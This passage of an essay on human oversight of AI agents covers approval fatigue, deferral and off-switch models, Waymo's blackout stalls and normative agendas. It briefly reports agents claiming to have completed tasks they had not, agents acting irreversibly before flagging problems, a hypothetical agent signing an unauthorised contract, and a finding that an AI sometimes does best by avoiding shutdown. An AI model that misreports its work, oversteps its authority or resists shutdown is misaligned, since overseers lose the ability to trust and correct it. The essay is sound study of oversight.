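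The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Streetsblog SF (2019) reported that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors later charged the operator, who had the least influence over the car's design, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

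Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Engineers could close this gap once they knew about it. Until then, the only protection was a person whom the company had left to do a dull job alone.

### Approving what an agent does

People who oversee software agents face a similar job at a much faster pace. Many agents ask for permission before they act, and their users have to judge each request while doing their own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this wears people out, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, reasoning and use of tools, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which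 is known as approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

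An automatic check, a separate program that reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the check missed, so adding every human reviewer would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, and might have been more careful with their employer's database. Even so, a professional should recognise these dangers on sight, and the danger in an order for sesame rolls from an unfamiliar supplier is much harder to spot.

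People are still needed even with the automatic check. It looks for kinds of harm that its developers anticipated, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company. If it blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. After a long stretch with nothing to approve, the user then has to judge the cases that neither the agent nor the check could resolve.

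Experienced users had already begun to change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which amounts to going from being in the loop to being on the loop.

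This is plausible because users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, which they can do only if they are following the work. But a count of interruptions does not show how many problems users missed. The same study found that, among Anthropic's business customers, humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may be supervising least closely where surprises are most likely. The data come from one company and mostly from software work.

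### The shortcuts developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise their agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Nearly all used agents at least several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put much of their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, then used four shortcuts to review the results.

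1. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.
2. They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
3. They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for signs of trouble.
4. They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar to them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. They are probably right about familiar work, but each shortcut becomes less reliable in a new situation. An agent may have to abandon its plan when something unexpected happens. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Skimming catches mistakes that look odd, but the most dangerous unfamiliar problems may look normal.

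The fourth is the most worrying because it makes people most trusting when they are least able to judge. One developer, who had never used a software library, said they usually had to trust the model in such cases. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". A third gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed, which helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

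Some developers were much stricter. One approved every line of code for important systems because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. The interviews cannot show how common each habit is or how many errors go unnoticed. The participants also mostly gave their agents small tasks, and longer tasks leave more to review and more time for something unexpected to happen.

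Mitchell and colleagues also fear a lasting decline, citing evidence that extended use of AI weakens critical thinking and professional skill. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They add that developers often train models on users' approvals, so tired users may teach agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim. The evidence for fatigue within a session is strong, but the evidence for lasting damage is early and mostly concerns using AI, not supervising it. The worry about training is reasonable, though nobody has yet shown that this effect occurs in practice.

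### Can better design restore oversight?

Much of this evidence comes from badly designed jobs, and perhaps people would do better in well-designed ones. Mitchell and colleagues think they would, and list dozens of possible improvements. An interface could make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions for reviewers to judge together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and ensure that the person who approves an action does not profit from it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the work should be stimulating and leave overseers some autonomy, though it accepts that good design may not stop someone with bad intentions.

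Mitchell and colleagues do not test their proposals. Sterz and colleagues report that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they see some during training. Making people think about a case before they decide also seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, although users like such systems less. However, the benefits are inconsistent across studies.

The most encouraging case is an American hotline for reports of child abuse, where software gave staff a risk score for each call (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, cited by Sterz and colleagues). An unplanned fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had another source of information besides the score and were still doing the job themselves, advantages that a person who only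 clicks "approve" lacks.

How a system asks for approval may also matter. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. People evidently engage more with a plan, though they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

Breaks and rotation alone look less promising. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so restoring a tired reviewer to that level would help little. The testers had no special training in oversight, and training might improve their early performance.

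Bainbridge recognised that simulators can keep operators' skills fresh but cannot simulate unknown faults, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. For the kitchen manager, a general strategy might be to check who is selling whenever anything about an order looks different, and to keep a day's worth of food in the freezer so that she can always say no.

Sterz and colleagues report that some critics want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, a method Mitchell and colleagues list, is one way to get this evidence. The software firm could send the manager a fake order from a fake liquidator one night without telling her, which would surprise her even though the firm had foreseen it.

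## When the system stops and asks a person

The manager would have less to watch for if the agent told her when it needed a decision from her. Deferral means that a system hands a decision to a person instead of acting. An agent that asks about every order would exhaust her, but one that asks only when it is seriously uncertain might call twice a year, and she would probably take those calls seriously. On the night of the bankruptcy, such an agent would stop at the liquidator's page and call her.

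Deferral works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, a competent person is available to answer, and waiting is safe. Even an agent that asks for help may reach someone who knows nothing about the subject, such as liquidators, or may reach the right person just before lunch, when there is little time to answer.

### What a question is worth

Asking a person can be the worse choice, even though it looks cautious. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants what is best for a person but is unsure whether a certain action would be good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

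Suppose the kitchen agent has found an order that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Ordering nothing is worth 0.

| | If the order is good (0.8) | If the order is bad (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders at once | +10 | −20 |
| It asks, and the manager decides correctly | +10 | 0 |
| It asks, and the manager decides wrongly | 0 | −20 |
| It orders nothing | 0 | 0 |

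Ordering at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A manager who never erred would allow the good order and block the bad one, so asking her would be worth 8. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Asking is therefore better than acting only if *e* is below one third. If the delay loses 1 point, the limit falls to one quarter, and if it loses 4 points or more, asking gains nothing, however good she is.

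Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the answer has no such reason to wait for someone who might get it wrong. Not waiting is sometimes right. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a car that is certain and mistaken will ignore an adult for the same reason, so the researchers warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

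A new situation should make the agent less certain, which raises the value of asking, but it also tends to raise *e*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect person as someone who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets an action of value *U* go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks the good order 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12 per cent of the time, and asking is worth about 5.4. Unfamiliar situations may well reverse this pattern. The manager could easily spot a slightly overpriced loaf but miss the far more harmful sesame because her screen doesn't show it.

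The value of asking also depends on which mistakes the manager makes. If she approves everything, asking is worth the same 4 points as acting, minus the penalty for delay. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If a manager caught that share of bad orders and passed every good one, asking would be worth about 4.5 points, so a delay penalty of more than about half a point would cancel the benefit.

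The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it knows things she doesn't. Letting the two communicate a little can even make the AI defer less. In the kitchen, only the agent has read the liquidator's terms and only the manager has read Friday's paper, and a prompt that just says "approve?" shares neither piece of information.

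*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The calculation still requires the error rate *e*, which nobody has measured for situations that have never occurred.

### A threshold for doubt

An agent also needs a rule for how much doubt should make it ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The paper's method, KnowNo, has a language model list several possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and takes the probability the model gives to each. Because language models often give wrong answers high probabilities, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the threshold from cases with known answers.

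With 99 such cases and a target of at most 10 per cent errors, it works like this:

1. People mark the right option in each of the 99 calibration cases.
2. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model gave the right option little chance.
3. The threshold is the score at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ in ascending order. Here *N* is 99 and ε is 0.1, so it is the 90th smallest score.
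4. In a new case, the robot scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both remain and the robot asks which one to use.

The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right option is kept at least 90 per cent of the time. If the person then picks it out, the robot chooses the right step at least that often.

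This argument also holds for weaker models. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one set of tests, the method still met its target, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67 to 86 per cent. Meeting such a guarantee can take a lot of a person's time. In another experiment, a robot arm sorting toy food by a person's tastes planned correctly in 76 per cent of trials, compared with a target of 75 per cent and a rate of 41 per cent without help. It asked at least one question in 92 per cent of trials.

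The guarantee fails when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the software firm calibrates the kitchen agent on 99 ordinary nights, when "reorder" was nearly always right. On the night of the bankruptcy, the model may give "reorder" a probability of 0.97. Only that option remains, so the agent presses the button without ringing anyone. The formula cannot detect that the source of the cases has changed.

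Even without such a change, the 90 per cent figure is an average over all cases. If one night in twenty is unusual, the agent can get every unusual night wrong and still be right 95 per cent of the time.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and the person helps faithfully. If the camera system misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may not ask for help.

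The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, shows that a system can ask for help at the wrong time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues let it ask an expert for its next move whenever its own choice was less decisive than usual. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed.

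*YRC-Bench* (2025) studies agents that must learn when to hand control to an expert, although they train without the expert and in different conditions from those they will face. It warns that a rule for when to ask is hard to validate reliably in advance.

### Do language models know when to ask?

Language models can ask questions in plain words, which should help, but they differ widely in how often they ask when the choice is left to them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks that lacked essential information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, they were on average 43 to 50 per cent of the way through the work.

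In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents judge when to ask for missing information. They removed, blurred or contradicted several essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. With full information, four leading models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves what to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent. The test is severe, since an agent that overlooks a single gap fails the whole task. Still, the GPT models seldom asked and filled the gaps with assumptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks but often too vaguely.

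A list of questions at the start would not have solved this, because most gaps came to light during the work, as the liquidator's page would. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the written task. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for finding gaps through relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases.

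An agent can also receive a clear warning and carry on. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. On average, the 17 models tested were correct 80.6 per cent of the time when they should act and 59.1 per cent when they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. In some tasks the warning appeared only after work had begun, and in 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning from a tool.

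The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. Seven of them cancelled a flight and only afterwards flagged the contradiction in the rebooking instructions. In such a case the agent does defer to a person, but too late for the answer to help. Liu and colleagues also found that conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of warning to act on. The kitchen agent would face such a conflict on the Sunday night, between a year of normal orders and one odd web page.

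Newer models do much better when their instructions tell them to ask first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork and required each agent to question a simulated client before starting work. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5 per cent on questions about what the client wanted and delivered fully working software in 67 per cent of jobs. The benefit of asking was clearest for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which succeeded in 6 per cent of jobs without asking, 49 per cent after asking and 75 per cent when it had the full requirements from the start. But these agents knew that information was missing, which an agent dealing with a bankrupt wholesaler would first have to find out.

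The system then has to ask about the right thing. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning problems. In one, two vehicles take people to appointments. The first has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and the second by 10:40, which makes no difference. The agent knows neither fact and has to ask. Across the whole test, four models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of similar facts that did not, so their questions only slightly favoured the facts that mattered. Part of the difficulty comes from the test's rule that the person may answer only questions about a specific thing. In a real kitchen, asking "Is there anything unusual I should know about?" might be enough for the person to mention the newspaper report.

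Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person who holds the information the agent lacks. After the agent proposed an unworkable plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. When a language model with no special adjustment played the same role, the figure was 7 per cent. Both *HiL-Bench* and *SWE-Clar* relied on language models to answer the agents' questions, so they probably overstate how much agents would gain by asking real people. The people in this study knew the missing fact and were at their desks, so a manager woken in the middle of the night would presumably do worse.

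### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote operator to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer.

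Most of the crossings went well. In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came faster than operators could answer them, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The company gave regulators a fuller account in January (Waymo (2026)), and the city's transport agency replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

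| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation climb well above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Fire crews set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
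| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports about the cars than at any other time |

Emergency dispatchers could not reach Waymo's staff either. They rang the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Stalled cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents in ten hours, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and SFMTA believes its staff were too busy to record many others.

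Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that the company at first withheld its figures as trade secrets. After Waymo released them, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED wrote of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", but 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not go on without outside help, or nearly two per car. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest, a little over 60 cars.

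Deferral failed here mainly because too few people were free to answer. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help with unrelated problems, such as a parked lorry or a roadworks sign. In the blackout, hundreds of cars with the same software met the same problem at once.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly the waits can grow. Only the 829 cars and the 70 operators are real figures, and the rest are assumptions. Suppose that all the cars are on the road at once, that all the operators serve them, that each answer takes one minute, and that each car asks again five minutes after its last answer. If nobody had to queue, the cars would make 829/6, or about 138, requests a minute, but the operators can answer only 70. The queue grows until the cars spend so long waiting that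 they ask only 70 questions a minute between them. Each car then asks once every 829/70 = 11.8 minutes. Five of those minutes are driving, so the time from question to answer is

829/70 − 5 ≈ 6.8 minutes.

Under the same assumptions, 70 operators could serve 420 cars with almost no queue, but each additional 70 cars would add a minute to every car's wait. The wait would fall sharply, to 1.8 minutes, if each car asked ten minutes after its last answer instead of five.

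Waymo's fix works in much the same way. The company had introduced the confirmation checks when it had far fewer cars. It now marks a region that has lost power, so that cars there have more context and request confirmation less often. It has also set up an alert for surges in requests about dark signals and says it has improved staffing for major incidents. These changes should help in the next blackout. They will help less with a different problem that disrupts the whole fleet, because somebody first has to recognise it and update the cars. Fewer requests also mean that cars cross more dark signals without human confirmation, which is an improvement only if their decisions are good. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they are, although operators had approved an unknown number of them.

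The kitchen agent could cause the same kind of jam. If a catering company runs 200 copies of it and they all buy from the same wholesaler, the only manager on duty at night will get 200 calls when the wholesaler fails.

### Is stopping a safe default?

A car that stops when it is unsure seems safer than one that guesses. In Tempe, Uber's car kept going when it should have braked, and a woman died. When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stable stop, ideally somewhere out of the way.

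A stop in the middle of an intersection may not qualify as a minimal risk condition. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should set minimum requirements for that condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he applies the point to remote assistance. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, it belongs in level 4, where a car does not depend on a person to get it out of trouble. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane as no human driver would, he thinks level 3 is arguably the right label, because the car still depends on a person.

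The off-switch game sets the value of being switched off at 0, but an unsafe stop might be worth −5, because an ambulance is behind the car or several hundred children will have no lunch. With the action still worth +10 or −20 at the same probabilities, acting is still worth 4 on average, but asking is now worth 7 − 15*e*. Asking is therefore better only if the person errs less than one time in five, rather than one in three. People have to be more reliable when stopping does harm, and in the blackout they also had less time for each question.

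Waymo's design is defensible for a single car, because a blocked street is usually better than a collision and a two-minute wait at a dark signal seldom hurts anybody. But the harm rises with the number of cars that stop, and the designers may not have considered whether hundreds could safely wait at once. Some of the stalled cars blocked other Waymo cars, and Smith notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats every car separately.

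A better default would often be for the system to do something safe and reversible until a person answers. A car could pull over before it asks. The kitchen agent could reserve bread at a shop that allows cancellations until six, then ring the manager. These options are not always available. A car at the front of a queue, for example, may have nowhere to pull over. Designers also have to arrange most such options ahead of time, just as they have to set the conditions for calling a person.

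Remote help also depends on wireless communication. Smith points out that if the outage had cut it off completely, the cars could not have received help, however many operators were on duty. He calls the conditions that night unusual but foreseeable, and the city, which has long prepared for another major earthquake, agrees. SFMTA has asked regulators to make companies write emergency plans scaled to their fleet size and rehearse them with local agencies. A California law also requires companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

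## Instructions written before the situation is known

A kitchen agent that cannot reach the manager at two in the morning has only the instructions she gave it beforehand. Reactive oversight, in which people intervene while a system acts or afterwards, does not help until she wakes up. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who use agents also need anticipatory oversight, which means deciding before the agent acts what rules and values it should follow and when it should call a person.

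Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. It drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to students, whom she has a duty to supervise. If she approved every message herself, she would hardly need an agent. If she only checked the overall results occasionally, she might not notice the problem until a student had gone weeks without help.

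### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda", a documented statement of the conditions under which the agent works. The agenda has four kinds of content, with examples in the last column.

| Content | What it settles | For the research group |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Keep correspondence moving and protect time for research |
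| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may decline meetings but may not send out unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | Values and duties to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Supervising students is part of the job |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand over to a person | The request is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, or refusals are piling up on one group |

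The agenda then cycles through three phases. In the specification phase she writes it, perhaps testing a draft on simulated messages. In the action phase the agent works within it, and other software enforces some of the limits, for example by blocking certain tools. In the inspection phase she reads the records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. After the first week she might add that supervision requests come before routine meetings.

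Managers can delegate to employees without writing all this down, because employees absorb what an organisation expects and a manager can ask them whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues think neither is reliable with an AI agent. A language model can discuss the importance of supervision fluently and may still not act accordingly.

The arrangement can fail at four points:

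1. **Specification.** She leaves out something her job requires, such as the priority of students.
2. **Translation.** The software can't put what she wrote into a form the agent can use. "Be fair to students" might become a fixed quota of meetings.
3. **Compliance.** The agent has usable instructions and breaks them, for example by forwarding a manuscript.
4. **Inspection.** Nobody compares the records with the agenda, or the records are too long or too thin to compare.

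The remedies differ, since rewriting the agenda won't help if the agent ignores it. One failure can also hide another. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which researchers deliberately provoked working agents and found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, which a manager who inspects only the agents' own reports would miss.

Inspection also gives the person more work. Baum and colleagues accept that the cycle will fail if she gets no support, and that a tidy agenda with regular inspection records can create an illusion of control. Tired people approve dangerous commands, and there is little reason to think they read logs more carefully. But she can choose when to read the logs, and she is more likely to see a pattern in a week of refusals than in a single refusal.

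### Behaviour that follows people's reasons

An agent can have an agenda in its instructions without being guided by it. To explain the difference, Baum and colleagues use "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it: tracing, which concerns who is responsible, and tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares tracking to the way the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of the room.

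Suppose a pupil with a sesame allergy joins a school, and the manager tells the agent that orders the school's food. If the agent changes its orders as a result, it is tracking her concern for the pupil. Another agent may have an equally clean record without tracking that concern, simply because the usual baker doesn't sell anything containing sesame.

A near (or "proximal") reason bears on a single act, such as braking now. A distant (or "distal") reason is a plan, value or duty that covers many acts. For driving, *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives reasons ranging from steering and overtaking to going home and respecting regulations. A self-driving car may slow, merge and give way exactly when it should and still fail a driver who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly. The research group's agent fails in the same way, though it has a sound near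 reason for every refusal.

It is not always clear whose reasons a system should track. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) points out that a car's design may make it respond more to the driver or more to people further up the chain of design and operation. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from a person's role, not from what she happens to want. The kitchen manager has a duty to protect allergic pupils even when she is thinking only about the budget. This settles a conflict between her wishes and her duties, but not one between her and the caterer. Baum and colleagues limit their account to agents with a single person in charge.

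Tracking is also hard to confirm in advance. The manager can change a line of the agenda and see whether the agent's orders change with it, but she can test only the changes she thinks of. The CoinRun agent, for example, seemed to track the coin until researchers moved it.

### Where the agenda runs out

The main objection to all this is that an agenda relies on its author's foresight, which by definition does not extend to unforeseen environments.

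Baum and colleagues expect the agenda to have gaps and rely on inspection to reveal them, which helps when a situation recurs. For situations the agent meets for the first time, they offer escalation triggers, including one for novelty. But that trigger fails if the agent doesn't notice that anything is new, so much of their approach to unforeseen situations has to depend on the claim that values and purposes apply to more situations than rules do.

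Values apply in more situations than specific instructions do. "Give the children a safe lunch" still applies on the night the wholesaler fails, when "press reorder by ten o'clock" is useless. But a value can still leave the agent unsure what to do. It may have to choose between cold sandwiches from a supermarket and a hot meal from a kitchen nobody has inspected, and the manager never ranked these options because she never had to choose between them.

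A new situation can also change whether a feature counts for or against an action. Baum and colleagues adopt this view, which comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, as a working assumption. For example, a low price is a reason to buy from the wholesaler, but it may be a warning when the seller is a liquidator offering mixed pallets.

In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent that may decline unsolicited media requests receives one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Adding "except from collaborators" to the permission would have prevented the problem, so they overstate their case when they say that no fuller version could have. But the person who gave the permission could not have listed every such exception, which is enough for their argument.

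### One night under two instructions

Suppose the manager gives the kitchen agent one strict rule, to buy only through the approved wholesaler's website. On the night of the bankruptcy, the liquidator is running that website. The rule allows the agent to buy a mixed pallet that nobody can return, but forbids it to buy sandwiches from the supermarket. If the agent buys the pallet, Monday's log will show full compliance. The manager could have named the company instead of the website, but then the agent could not have bought anything.

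Suppose the manager gives the agent a purpose instead: make sure the children have a safe and affordable lunch. The agent leaves the liquidator's page and finds another wholesaler, which is better than anything the rule allowed. But this wholesaler charges twice as much for a single order as for a contract to the end of term. The agent reasons that the contract is the affordable choice and signs it. Lunch arrives on time, but the school is now tied for three months to a firm nobody has checked. The manager is furious, yet she can't point to anything in her instruction that the agent disobeyed.

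She could combine the two:

- Provide a safe lunch.
- Commit the school to nothing beyond tomorrow.
- Buy only from sellers that list every allergen.
- If the seller has changed, ring me, and if I don't answer, order something we can cancel by six.

This is suspiciously good, because it is easy to write with hindsight. But a cautious manager who knew nothing about liquidators could have written the second line on the agent's first day, since it limits the harm a mistake can do, whatever its cause. Limits on money, duration and irreversibility are probably the part of an agenda that works best in situations nobody foresaw. Their drawback is that one day the three-month contract will be the best option and the agent will have to pass it up.

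### Contracts have the same problem

Lawyers and economists have long studied instructions that don't cover every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the goal that designers give an AI system with a contract between people. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every contingency, and they observe that human contracts are usually incomplete, perhaps unavoidably.

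People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and shared norms supply much of what the text leaves out. If a baker's contract specifies the number of rolls, the price and the delivery time but doesn't mention mould, a court would normally still require the rolls to be fit to eat, and most bakers would be ashamed to argue otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps in its instructions the same way. Such an agent would consider both what the manager wrote and what anyone in catering would take for granted, such as that a school doesn't sign a term's contract at two in the morning.

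This supports the claim that purposes cover more situations than rules, provided the agent knows the customs around them. Language models have an advantage here because their training text is full of law, etiquette and complaints about bad suppliers. But the comparison has weak points. A court fills a gap months later, after the children have eaten the lunch. The baker behaves well partly because he could lose money and customers, and an agent has no comparable stake. Norms also take time to form. People broadly agree about mouldy rolls, but there is hardly any custom yet for what an AI agent may sign while its owner is asleep.

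### Three developers' documents

The agent has other instructions besides the school's. Companies that develop models write general documents about how the models should behave, and these have to cover situations that neither the companies nor their customers have imagined.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes clear rules and decision procedures from good judgement, and mostly favours judgement. The earlier constitution was basically a list of principles, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic came to think its models needed to understand why certain behaviour matters. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one of the main problems was that Claude struggled to apply the older guidelines to new situations. Some firm rules remain, including a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude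 AI Constitution*, 2026). The rest also gives specific guidance, with ranked priorities and many worked examples, as Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a formal order of authority that still applies, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, the businesses that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the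 limits set by both. The update also adds a default that models follow relevant social norms, which is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommended.

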